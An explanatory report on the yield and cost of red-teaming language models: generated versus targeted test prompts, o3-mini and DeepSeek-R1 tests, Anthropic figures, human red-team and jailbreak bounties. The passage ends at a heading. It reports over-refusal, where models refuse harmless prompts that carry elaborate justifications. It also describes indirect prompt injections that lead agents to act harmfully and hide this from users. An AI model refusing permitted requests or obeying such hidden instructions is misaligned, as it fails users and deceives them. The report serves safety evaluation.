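# Why large sets of synthetic test prompts find few rule violations, and how far targeted generation helps

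## What counts as a violation, and how is the yield of a test set measured?

Companies build chatbots, customer-service assistants and in-car voice systems on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. These systems must follow rules, such as giving no help with weapons, making no promises the company cannot honour, and answering in the format the customer asked for. Developers check whether the systems follow these rules by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Writing good test prompts by hand is slow and expensive, so developers also use other language models to write prompts by the thousand or the hundred thousand, but most of these prompts do not lead to a violation.

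An automated test has three steps, which *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes for a DeepMind chatbot. A generator, usually a language model, writes a prompt. The target model, meaning the model or application under test, answers it. A judge then decides whether the answer breaks a rule. The judge may be a person, another language model, a classifier trained for the purpose or a few lines of code, such as the Python function Perez and colleagues mention, which looks for social security numbers in the reply. Their main experiment used a classifier of offensive language. The generator wrote 500,000 conversation-opening questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%).

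A smaller, invented example shows what such a percentage contains. An online shop's support assistant must never promise a refund, because only staff may grant one. A developer has a generator write 1,000 customer messages, sends each to the assistant once, and has a model judge read the replies. The judge flags 8. An employee reads those 8 and confirms that 5 promise a refund; the other 3 only quote the shop's refund policy. The 5 violations have two causes. In four of them, the customer mentioned that a staff member had already agreed to a refund, and the assistant treated the matter as settled. In the fifth, the customer wanted to cancel an order, and the assistant confused cancelling with refunding.

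### Where the rules come from

A constraint is a rule that the target's output must satisfy. A violation is an output that breaks a constraint, and a violating input is the prompt that produced the violation. Constraints come from a content policy, the developer who builds an application on the model, or the user's request.

The company that makes the model writes the content policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which nobody can override, from a larger set of defaults, which developers and users can override. Helping someone make a bomb breaks a hard rule. The rule against abusive language is a default, and a user can override it by asking for a comic roasting, so the same insulting paragraph may be a violation in one conversation and acceptable in another. A violation need not be dangerous. For example, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the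 model demands an ethical justification before writing a business plan for a tobacco company.

The refund rule is a developer's instruction. Other developer instructions are more mechanical. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a set of training tasks from OpenAI, includes rules such as replying only in valid JSON (a standard data format), avoiding any mention of competitors and never revealing a PIN. Real call centres have longer rulebooks. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the guidelines of real businesses. Some of these rules hold throughout a conversation (always show empathy), some prescribe a sequence of steps (how to book a flight), and some apply only in certain situations (transfer the customer at once if they ask for a human).

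Users set constraints whenever they ask for something specific. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants, including BMW's own, with requests such as one for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. An assistant that suggests a Chinese restaurant, or an Italian one rated 3.5, violates a constraint.

When these sources conflict, someone has to decide which rule the output should have followed. Guo and colleagues give an exact procedure. It starts with all possible replies and goes through the sources in order of authority: the model's maker, the developer, the user, and last the output of any tools the model has called. At each step, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy the new instructions. If that would leave none, it ignores the new instructions. For example, if a shop forbids its assistant to promise refunds and a customer insists on such a promise,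 no reply can satisfy both, so the customer's demand is ignored. The assistant then commits a violation if it promises the refund, but not if it refuses.

### What a program can check

Some constraints are easy to check with code. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls length, format and required keywords hard constraints, and matters such as style and content soft constraints. It tested how often code and a language model, QwQ-32B, could pick which of two replies followed an instruction better. When the worse reply broke only hard constraints, code chose correctly in 60.6% of cases and the model in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code chose correctly in 13.2% of cases and the model in 48.1%. Both methods made many errors, even on the constraints they handled better. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with instructions, divides the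 checking in a similar way, using functions to score formatting and vocabulary and a model judge to score meaning and business or legal requirements.

One test can need both a program and a model judge. In the in-car study, a program compared the restaurant's cuisine, rating and other fields with the request, and a model judge scored the spoken reply for relevance, brevity and whether it offered a next step. Sorokin and colleagues counted the test as a failure if either score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.75. BMW's experts advised on this setup, which is reasonable, but whoever sets the threshold partly decides what counts as a violation. A threshold of 0.6 or 0.9 would give a different number of failures for the same replies.

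Searching for the word "refund" is not enough to check the refund rule. The search would flag every reply that quotes the policy and miss a reply telling the customer that the money will be back by Friday. The check needs a judge that understands the sentence, and such judges make mistakes. Yang and colleagues chose violations that were hard to spot and planted them in customer-service dialogues, and GPT-5 missed between 16% and 22% of them.

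### Yield, and the measures it can hide

Yield is the share of test prompts that draw a violation. The judge and the employee disagree about three replies, so the shop's test has two yields, one for each of their counts. A published yield means little unless the reader knows which kind of count it uses. If writing, answering and judging each message costs 2 cents, and the employee's time costs $4 per flagged reply, the whole test costs $20 for the automated steps and $32 for the employee's review.

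| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yield according to the judge | 8 ÷ 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Yield confirmed by a person | 5 ÷ 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Number of confirmed violations | 8 − 3 | 5 |
| Distinct kinds of violation | sorted by cause | 2 |
| Cost per confirmed violation | $52 ÷ 5 | $10.40 |
| Cost per distinct kind | $52 ÷ 2 | $26 |

The 3.7% that Perez and colleagues report is a yield according to the judge. The shop's confirmed yield of 0.5% is more reliable, but the employee read only the flagged replies, so nobody knows how many promises are in the other 992. The confirmed yield also rests on only five violations. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so a rival generator that finds 8 confirmed violations in 1,000 messages would not yet be shown to be better.

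The number of violations found depends on the size of the test set as well as the yield. With 2,000 messages, the developer would expect ten confirmed violations at the same 0.5% yield. When testing time is fixed, the number also depends on how fast the target responds. Sorokin and colleagues gave every method the same number of hours, and because a slow target answers fewer prompts in that time, they reported the share of tests that failed alongside the raw count of failures.

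Yield doesn't measure diversity, meaning how many different kinds of violation a method finds, so diversity needs its own count. Suppose the developer, after seeing the results, asks for another 1,000 messages in which the customer mentions an earlier agreement with staff, and 100 of the replies contain a promise. Yield has risen from 0.5% to 10%, but the developer has learned almost nothing, because all 100 violations have a cause that was already on the list. In practice, increasing one measure can reduce the other. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) found that a search rewarded for variety turned up fewer failures but more types of failure than one rewarded only for finding failures.

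The cost of finding a violation depends heavily on how many false alarms the judge raises. If the shop's judge had flagged 80 replies, and only the same 5 were real violations, reading them would have cost $320 and each confirmed violation would have cost $68. When violations are rare, finding each one can be expensive even if the prompts are cheap, because someone has to read the false alarms.

Researchers usually compare methods under a fixed query budget, which limits the number of calls to the target or the time a method may use, rather than the money. In the in-car study of variety, each run had a limit of two hours. Guo and colleagues gave their generator a fixed number of calls to a tool that tries out a prompt and returns the verdict. The shop used 1,000 calls, or 200 per confirmed violation.

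### Why the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time

All of these figures come from sending each message once. Sending the same 1,000 messages again may not produce the same five violations. A language model's replies vary because it computes a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, but a commercial service can still give different replies to the same message. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to server load. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. That can change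 which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for rule-keeping. Four small open models each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures, and a model judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, though some of that came from the judge labelling identical text inconsistently. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which makes sense if the models had no clear rule for them.

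Larger and newer models also vary between attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single attempts. It completed 430 tasks at least once but only 44 every time. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier, with a success rate of 58% on single attempts and an estimated 47% for twenty successes in a row. These figures measure task completion rather than rule-following, so they do not carry over to violations, but a developer who ran each task only once would have misjudged GPT-5.2's reliability.

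Repetition also changes what a success rate means. If a prompt draws a violation with probability *p* on each try, it does so at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose there are two versions of the shop's assistant. In one, five particular messages always draw a promise and the other 995 never do. In the other, every message has a 0.5% chance of drawing one. A single pass gives both a yield of about 0.5%. If every message is instead sent 20 times and counted as violating when any of the 20 replies breaks the rule, the first version's yield is still 0.5%, but the second's rises to about 9.5%, or 95 messages, solely because of the repetition.

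The literature's usual measure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is normally the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed, and that some studies allow one try at each goal while others allow hundreds. A goal is something like one forbidden request. With 50 tries per goal, an attack success rate of 60% may correspond to a yield per prompt of a few percent.

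### Unguided and targeted generation

The shop's test was unguided because the generator wrote all 1,000 messages without using the assistant's replies. It would still have been unguided if the developer had listed 50 topics, from late parcels to lost passwords, and asked for 20 messages on each. Such a list spreads the test more evenly and may well be worth having, but the assistant's replies still wouldn't have affected what the generator wrote next. Sorokin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, ASTRAL, which works through combinations of topic and style. On the safety tests, ASTRAL found more failures than random and combinatorial sampling for only two of six models.

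Targeted generation uses the target's responses to steer later prompts towards violations. The developer might show the generator which messages came closest to drawing a promise and have it write variations on those. A yes-or-no verdict from the judge gives little guidance here, since nearly every verdict is no. Sorokin and colleagues therefore had the judge in their safety tests grade each reply on a continuous scale from unsafe to safe, so that the search could distinguish prompts that nearly caused a violation from those that came nowhere close. Developers can also change the generator itself. Perez and colleagues generated their 500,000 questions without guidance, then used the ones that had drawn offensive replies as examples to imitate and as training data. They later trained the generator with a reward for drawing more such replies.

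The yield of a targeted method should be measured over all its calls to the target, including those used for searching. Suppose a search makes 900 calls that find no violations, then draws 40 violations with its last 100 prompts. Its yield is 40% over those last 100 prompts but 4% over all 1,000 calls, and the 4% is the figure to compare with the shop's 0.5%.

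## Why do large sets of generated prompts find so few violations?

The shop's 1,000 generated messages led to five refund promises. Many targets break their rules less often than that, so even a large test set can find almost no violations. If a share *p* of a generator's prompts lead to violations, a test of *n* prompts finds *np* violations on average. If the prompts are drawn independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, because each prompt has a 1 − *p* chance of not leading to a violation.

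| Yield (*p*) | Expected violations in 1,000 prompts | Chance that 1,000 prompts find none | Chance that 10,000 prompts find none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 99% | 90% | about 300,000 |

At a yield of 1%, a developer who sends 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find a violation. At 0.1%, more than a third of such tests find nothing. At 0.001%, even 10,000 prompts will probably find nothing. After 1,000 prompts without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident only that the yield is below about 0.3% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of prompts). That limit applies to this generator's messages, which may differ from what customers write.

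False alarms also cost more per violation as *p* falls. If the shop's judge still wrongly flags 3 replies in 1,000 at a yield of 0.001%, the shop has to send 100,000 messages and read about 300 false alarms to find one violation on average. Finding that violation then costs about $3,200 instead of $10.40.

### Why *p* is small

The value of *p* depends on the generator as well as the target. If we sort the possible prompts into kinds, *p* is the sum of *q* × *v* over all kinds, where *q* is the share of the generator's prompts that belong to a kind and *v* is the chance that a prompt of that kind leads to a violation. In the shop's follow-up test, messages that mentioned an earlier agreement with staff led to a promise 10% of the time. If about 40 of the original 1,000 messages mentioned such an agreement, they would add 4% × 10% = 0.4% to the yield, or about four of the five violations.

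A target can therefore have a serious weakness that hardly affects *p*. Suppose the assistant promises a refund 80% of the time when a customer writes on behalf of a relative who has died, but the generator writes such a message only once in 100,000. This weakness adds 0.0008 percentage points to the yield, and a test of 10,000 messages has a 90% chance of including no such message.

Generators concentrate on a few kinds of text. A language model favours probable words, so it tends to produce common ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different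 models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching to a second generator may add less variety than a developer expects.

A score above the 0.8 threshold does not always mean that two answers express the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, apparently because any two answers to one question have a lot in common. The pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains.

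Their most useful evidence for testers doesn't rely on embeddings. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. In 604 answers (80.5%) it was a river, and only 45 answers used any of the 23 rarest comparisons. A request for messages from unhappy customers presumably also produces one dominant idea, such as a late parcel. The generator does produce rarer ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompting brings out more variety. But a developer who doesn't know which rare idea to ask for has to generate many messages about late parcels before getting one.

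Safety training also limits what a generator will write. *AutoRed* (2025) compares three models that wrote adversarial prompts from a data set of 50,000 items. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512 usable prompts, and the larger Mistral-Large produced 1,944. Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none, probably because its safety training was stronger.

Training the target lowers *v* for the prompts that developers already know about. When testers find prompts that draw violations, developers can train the next model on them. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), one newly discovered class of attack succeeded about 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASTRAL* that published test sets can lose their value in the same way, because developers may train on them. The remaining weaknesses are then likely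 to involve prompts that testers and their generators seldom write.

This argument is weaker for a developer's own rules. The large AI companies have trained their models for years to refuse requests for help with weapons. They also train models to follow developers' instructions in general, but nobody trained the shop's assistant on this particular refund rule, so it may still break the rule fairly often when it answers ordinary messages.

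### Repetition

Model-written prompts also repeat one another. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for 1,000 exam questions in 200 batches of five. Each batch started from a blank conversation, so the model had no access to its earlier questions. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50, meaning that their embeddings had a similarity above 0.85. The figure was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. These figures come from single runs and depend on the embedding model. With a different one, the packaging figure fell to 0.8%. Nobody measured repetition in messages to an online shop here, but those messages cover a narrow subject, so they may behave more like exam questions than like packaging ideas.

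Repetition raises the chance of finding no violations but leaves their average number at *np*, because a near-copy of a violating input will often draw a violation too. Suppose that 1,000 prompts consist of 200 ideas in five wordings each, and that either all five wordings of an idea draw a violation or none do. At a yield of 0.1%, the chance of finding no violations is then 0.999^200, or 82%, compared with 37% for 1,000 independent prompts. When the test does find a violation, it finds the same one five times. So repetition does more to explain why large sets find few kinds of violation than why their yield is low.

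Removing duplicates is cheap, but it doesn't make the remaining prompts unusual. Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini estimate, for each of 1,000 packaging ideas, how likely another model was to propose the same one. It put 852 ideas at 10% or more, yet only 26 of those were near-duplicates of an earlier idea. The estimates are rough, but most of the ideas seem to have been obvious without being repeats. They then recorded accepted ideas, rejected near-copies, and pointed the model towards neglected categories. This removed the late duplicates in all three subjects, at a cost of about 50 cents per 1,000 ideas. Developers who generate prompts in bulk should probably do something similar. Their prompts will differ more from one another, but nothing in the procedure directs them towards violations.

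### Why a developer can't simply cover everything

A developer could list the features that a prompt can have and test every combination, rather than rely on the prompts a generator tends to produce. Sorokin and colleagues calculated how long this would take for eight features, such as topic, persuasion technique and rate of misspelling, with five values each. There would be 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, and testing them all at 5 seconds each would take more than 22 days.

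The number of combinations depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the features. A safety study with eight features had only 5,600 combinations, which would take less than 8 hours to test. An in-car study with 13 features had 11.7 million, which would take almost two years.

Time is the weaker part of this objection, because a developer can run many tests at once. Running 100 in parallel cuts the 22 days to about five and a half hours. At the shop's price of 2 cents per message, the whole set costs about $7,800, which a company could afford. But the set would include only one message for each combination, sent once, and a combination such as "rude, misspelled, about a late parcel" describes an enormous number of possible messages.

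The list also covers only the features that somebody thought of. If the shop's developer varied topic, tone, length and spelling, no combination would include a customer who mentions an earlier agreement with staff. The developer can easily add that feature once they know about it, but each new feature with five values makes the list five times as long. Testers can shorten the list by requiring only that every combination of values for any four features appears at least once. In the safety study by Sorokin and colleagues, a method of this type found about as many failures as random sampling.

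### Ten thousand prompts for o3-mini

In January 2025, OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to a test version of its reasoning model o3-mini. For *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent this version 10,080 prompts written by ASTRAL, a tool several of them had built. ASTRAL combines 14 categories of harm with 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, and writes the same number of prompts for each of the 420 combinations.

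GPT-3.5 generated the prompts. For each category, it could consult 20 example prompts that had drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5 itself. These failures of an older model gave it some help, but the test was unguided because the generator never used o3-mini's replies. One set of prompts, from November 2024, had three versions. The first used only the category examples, the second added examples of writing styles and persuasion, and the third also drew on web searches for recent news. A second, larger set from January 2025 used all of these features.

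| Test set | Prompts | Stopped as policy violations | Flagged unsafe by the judge | Confirmed unsafe by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November, category examples only | 1,260 | 707 | 19 | 8 |
| November, with style examples | 1,260 | 762 | 10 | 9 |
| November, with style examples and news | 1,260 | 565 | 20 | 15 |
| January, with style examples and news | 6,300 | 2,457 | 73 | 55 |
| Total | 10,080 | 4,491 | 122 | 87 |

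The judge, also GPT-3.5, flagged 122 replies as unsafe and labelled another 29 "unknown". The researchers read all 151 and confirmed 79 of the flagged replies and 8 of the unknown ones as violations. The total, 87, is 0.86% of the prompts.

Nobody read the 9,929 results that the judge labelled safe. Ugarte and colleagues had tested this judge on 353 unsafe replies from GPT-3.5, and it labelled about 9% of them safe. If it missed the same share of o3-mini's violations, it missed about nine, which would hardly change the yield. But o3-mini's violations were often borderline, so the judge may have missed more.

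OpenAI's service stopped 4,491 of the prompts (45%) with a policy-violation error, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these results as safe, which is reasonable for a test of the whole service. For the model alone, the better figure is 87 violations among the 5,589 prompts that apparently reached it, a yield of 1.6%. The researchers did not know whether OpenAI would keep the filter after the launch, and they recommended rerunning the stopped prompts if OpenAI removed it.

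The violations were also unevenly spread. Each category had 720 prompts, but controversial topics and politics accounted for 33 of the 87 violations, animal abuse for 14, and terrorism and organised crime for 13. Self-harm had none. In the January set, 6.4% of the political prompts led to a violation, compared with 0.4% of all the others. Many of those prompts referred to Donald Trump's pardons for people convicted over the January 6 attack, which he had only just issued.

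One explanation is that o3-mini's safety training could not have covered such a recent event, which would fit the idea that training removes failures on familiar prompts first. But political replies are also harder to judge. GPT-3.5 flagged some of them because they could undermine the rule of law and public trust, a much vaguer fault than giving instructions for a weapon. The researchers acknowledged this difficulty, noting that a reply defending civilian gun use looks different in Spain, where they work, than it might elsewhere.

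### The same prompts on other models

Ugarte and colleagues had already sent the 3,780 November prompts to older models. The judge flagged 752 replies from GPT-3.5 (19.9%), 166 from GPT-4 (4.4%) and 215 from GPT-4o (5.7%), compared with 49 from o3-mini (1.3%). All four figures are based on the judge's flags, because nobody confirmed the older models' violations.

Newer models do seem to be safer on these prompts, but the raw rates overstate the improvement. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because the generator's examples were prompts that had already worked against it. o3-mini had the help of the filter, which the older models lacked and which stopped 2,034 of the 3,780 prompts. The judge flagged 2.8% of the 1,746 that apparently got through. That is still below GPT-4's rate, but slightly above the 2.5% for Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that Arrieta and colleagues had ranked as less safe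 than o3-mini. Leaving out the blocked prompts is probably unfair to o3-mini, since the filter presumably stopped the most blatant requests, and the model might have refused most of those anyway.

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran a companion test on the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, they report sending it the 1,260 November prompts that included news and confirming 151 unsafe replies, a yield of 11.98%. The same prompts produced 15 violations from o3-mini, or 1.19%. Part of the gap is again due to the filter, which stopped 44.8% of the prompts for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 ran on the researchers' own server without a filter. Without the stopped prompts, o3-mini's yield is 2.2%, still less than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's.

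The same prompts, from the same generator and scored by the same judge, exposed few violations in o3-mini but many in DeepSeek-R1, so the low yield on o3-mini does not show that the prompts were useless. DeepSeek-R1's violations were also more severe, easier to recognise and present in every category. Prompts with technical terms or role-play worked best against it, while slang and unusual dialects together accounted for only 8% of its violations.

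The two tests also show that false alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies when violations are rarer. People rejected 13 of the judge's 161 flags for DeepSeek-R1 (8%) and 7 of its 20 flags for o3-mini (35%).

### Saturated test sets in 2026

These tests are almost two years old, but developers have since reported similar or lower yields on much newer models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic says that its standard sets of single harmful and harmless requests are saturated. This means that nearly every model gets a nearly perfect score, so the sets no longer show which model is better or what still needs fixing. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.64% of the harmful requests across seven languages.

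Anthropic responded by generating a much larger and harder set, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas. That made 140,000 prompts, compared with 6,000 in the handwritten set. Anthropic experimented with rewriting the harmful prompts to make their bad intent less explicit. The generated prompts were all in English, so the fair comparison is with the English part of the handwritten set.

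| Model | Yield of handwritten harmful prompts, English | Yield of generated, harder harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% |

The harder prompts raised the yield a little for three models and not at all for Opus 4.6. The handwritten set also covered high-yield explosives, which the generated set left out, so small differences in yield between the two sets mean little. Still, a yield of 0.82% on 70,000 harmful prompts is about 570 bad replies, so a very large set can produce plenty of violations for a developer to study if someone is willing to pay for all the prompts.

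The results were very different for harmless prompts, where refusing is a violation. Anthropic had rewritten these prompts to include elaborate justifications and academic settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.04% of the handwritten English ones. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 0.04% to 6.01%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long explanation as a sign that the user was hiding something.

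This is the best case for unguided generation in the recent evidence. One change in style moved thousands of prompts into a kind where *v* happened to be high, and nobody needed to use the model's replies to steer them. But it worked only because someone chose the right change, and the same set found almost no violations in Opus 4.6, which refused 0.04%.

OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests of robustness. Scores had passed 97% on several of its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool that the model reads.

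Scores on a saturated set can also fall again. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests, about 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the set by then, for example by adding a category on illegal drugs. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes results on usage policy prompts as similar to those of earlier models, but mentions some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A fixed set is therefore still worth running on each new model, even if it usually finds few violations.

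### When a low yield is good news

A low yield can mean that the target model has few weaknesses or that the generator missed them, and a developer cannot tell which from the yield alone. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) illustrates the difference. Without any attack, leading models had violation rates near zero on harmful requests. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safety training, the Claude models still had very low rates, while some others failed far more often. A developer who saw only the results on plain requests would have had little reason to distinguish between these models.

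Test prompts can also find few violations because the model refuses too much. If the shop's assistant answered every message with only an apology, it would never promise a refund. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), which uses generated prompts, Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but gave a substantive answer to only 78% to 84% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Models in that benchmark that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Developers should therefore measure both safety and how often the model refuses harmless prompts, as Anthropic did.

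Violations are easy to find in weak models, as they were in Perez and colleagues' chatbot in 2022. When Ugarte and colleagues tested Mistral on one set of 1,260 prompts, 368 of its replies (29%) were flagged. Sorokin and colleagues left several small models out of their in-car study because more than 90% of the tests failed in preliminary runs. Newer models can also be weak. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had a violation rate of 11.67% without any attack. If 12% of unguided prompts draw a violation, a set of 25 has a 96% chance of drawing at least one, so a developer has little reason to use a more sophisticated method until the model stops failing on unguided prompts.

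## What do human prompt writers find, and what do they cost?

When unguided prompts stop finding violations, a developer can pay people to write better ones. Human testers read each reply and adjust their next prompt, a process that targeted generation tries to automate. Their prompts find violations more often than unguided ones, but each costs far more.

### Paying by the task

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic, which recruited 324 people in the US, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The assistant offered two replies at every turn and the worker picked the worse one, which doubled the chances to catch a violation. Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to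 4.

Human prompt writers made 38,961 attempts and reported success in about 35% of them. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. At a 35% success rate, each success cost about $4.30 to $5.40 on average. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so a success took at most about 17 minutes on average.

Success was this cheap partly because about 70% of the attempts were on models whose only protection, if any, was a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The workers also judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, they often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

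Human prompt writers also repeat themselves. About 50 crowdworkers wrote roughly 80% of the attempts, and some reused one template with different words filled in, because their pay per task didn't depend on originality. None of the crowdworkers tested whether the models would write harmful code, and their data also lacked a type of role-play attack that Anthropic's own staff found.

For *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose a category, such as insults or physical harm, wrote a prompt for it and earned double if the prompt triggered a failure. The team collected 8,881 prompts this way. The paper doesn't give the basic rate or the number of bonuses, so the cost per success is unknown. The bonus may encourage better prompts, but the developer still pays the basic fee for prompts that trigger no failure. If every prompt earns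 a fee *w* and a share *s* of prompts succeed, each success costs *w*/*s* for all the writing plus *w* for the bonus. That is about 3.9 times the fee at a success rate of 35%, and 101 times the fee at 1%.

Human-written prompts become a fixed test set once people stop reading replies and rewriting the prompts, and such a set can also produce a low rate of violations. On the public part of this set, a model judge labelled about 1.6% of ChatGPT's replies unsafe, averaged over the categories, compared with 58% for BLOOM, an older open model.

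### How the time per failure grows

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, measured how long people need to find one failure in a classifier. The researchers had trained it to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but still got past the classifier.

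The contractors needed 20 minutes to find each failure in the first version of the classifier. After Redwood trained it on passages that had fooled earlier versions, the time rose to 44 minutes. The lab also built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes before the training and 26 minutes after, which was still longer than they had needed without it on the first version. Ziegler and colleagues give no pay rates. At $20 an hour, which Anthropic paid some of its workers, the cost of finding a failure without the tool would have risen from about $7 to $15.

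Random testing did not detect this improvement. Redwood had people label 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier and the trained one each wrongly accepted two of those 2,447.

In a much larger effort, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra classifiers screening its inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. Participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

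No one succeeded, so there is no average time per success. The rule of thumb from the previous section, 3 divided by the number of trials, gives an upper limit of about one success per 1,600 hours. This generously assumes that every hour was equally likely to produce a success, though testers differ greatly in skill. The goal was also much harder than getting a single violation, and participants did extract some harmful information. The guarded model also refused many harmless requests, which accounts for part of its strength.

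The hours testers spent are hard to count. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and participants' own reports. In a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers reported how long each attack took to develop. When counting queries, the researchers left out anyone whose queries the classifiers seldom refused, because they might have been using their access for other purposes.

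### The 2025 prompt injection competition

More recent figures come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. Participants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. These agents are models that act through tools such as email, a code editor or a web browser. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model judged the reply.

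*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models over three weeks. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The prizes totalled $40,000, or $4.63 per success.

The attack success rate, meaning the share of single attempts that succeeded, ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12 attempts per success) to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200). Successes continued at a roughly steady rate over the three weeks, so the attackers had not run out of weaknesses to find.

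The $4.63 figure counts only prize money, so it leaves out most of the cost of labour. The competition's hours are unknown, but if each attempt took just one minute, the attempts took about 4,500 hours in total and the prizes paid less than $9 an hour. At a wage of $20 an hour, the average success would have cost about $10.50 and a success against Opus 4.5 about $67.

Other competitions have similar prizes. The competition in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) had a prize pool of $37,500. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200 and the overall winner earned $8,000. When the prize pool is fixed, the prize money per success depends heavily on how many people take part.

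The 8,648 successes also contain repeats. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical prompts, and in four of them a single person had written every prompt. One family had 63 prompts and worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models.

### What a success costs

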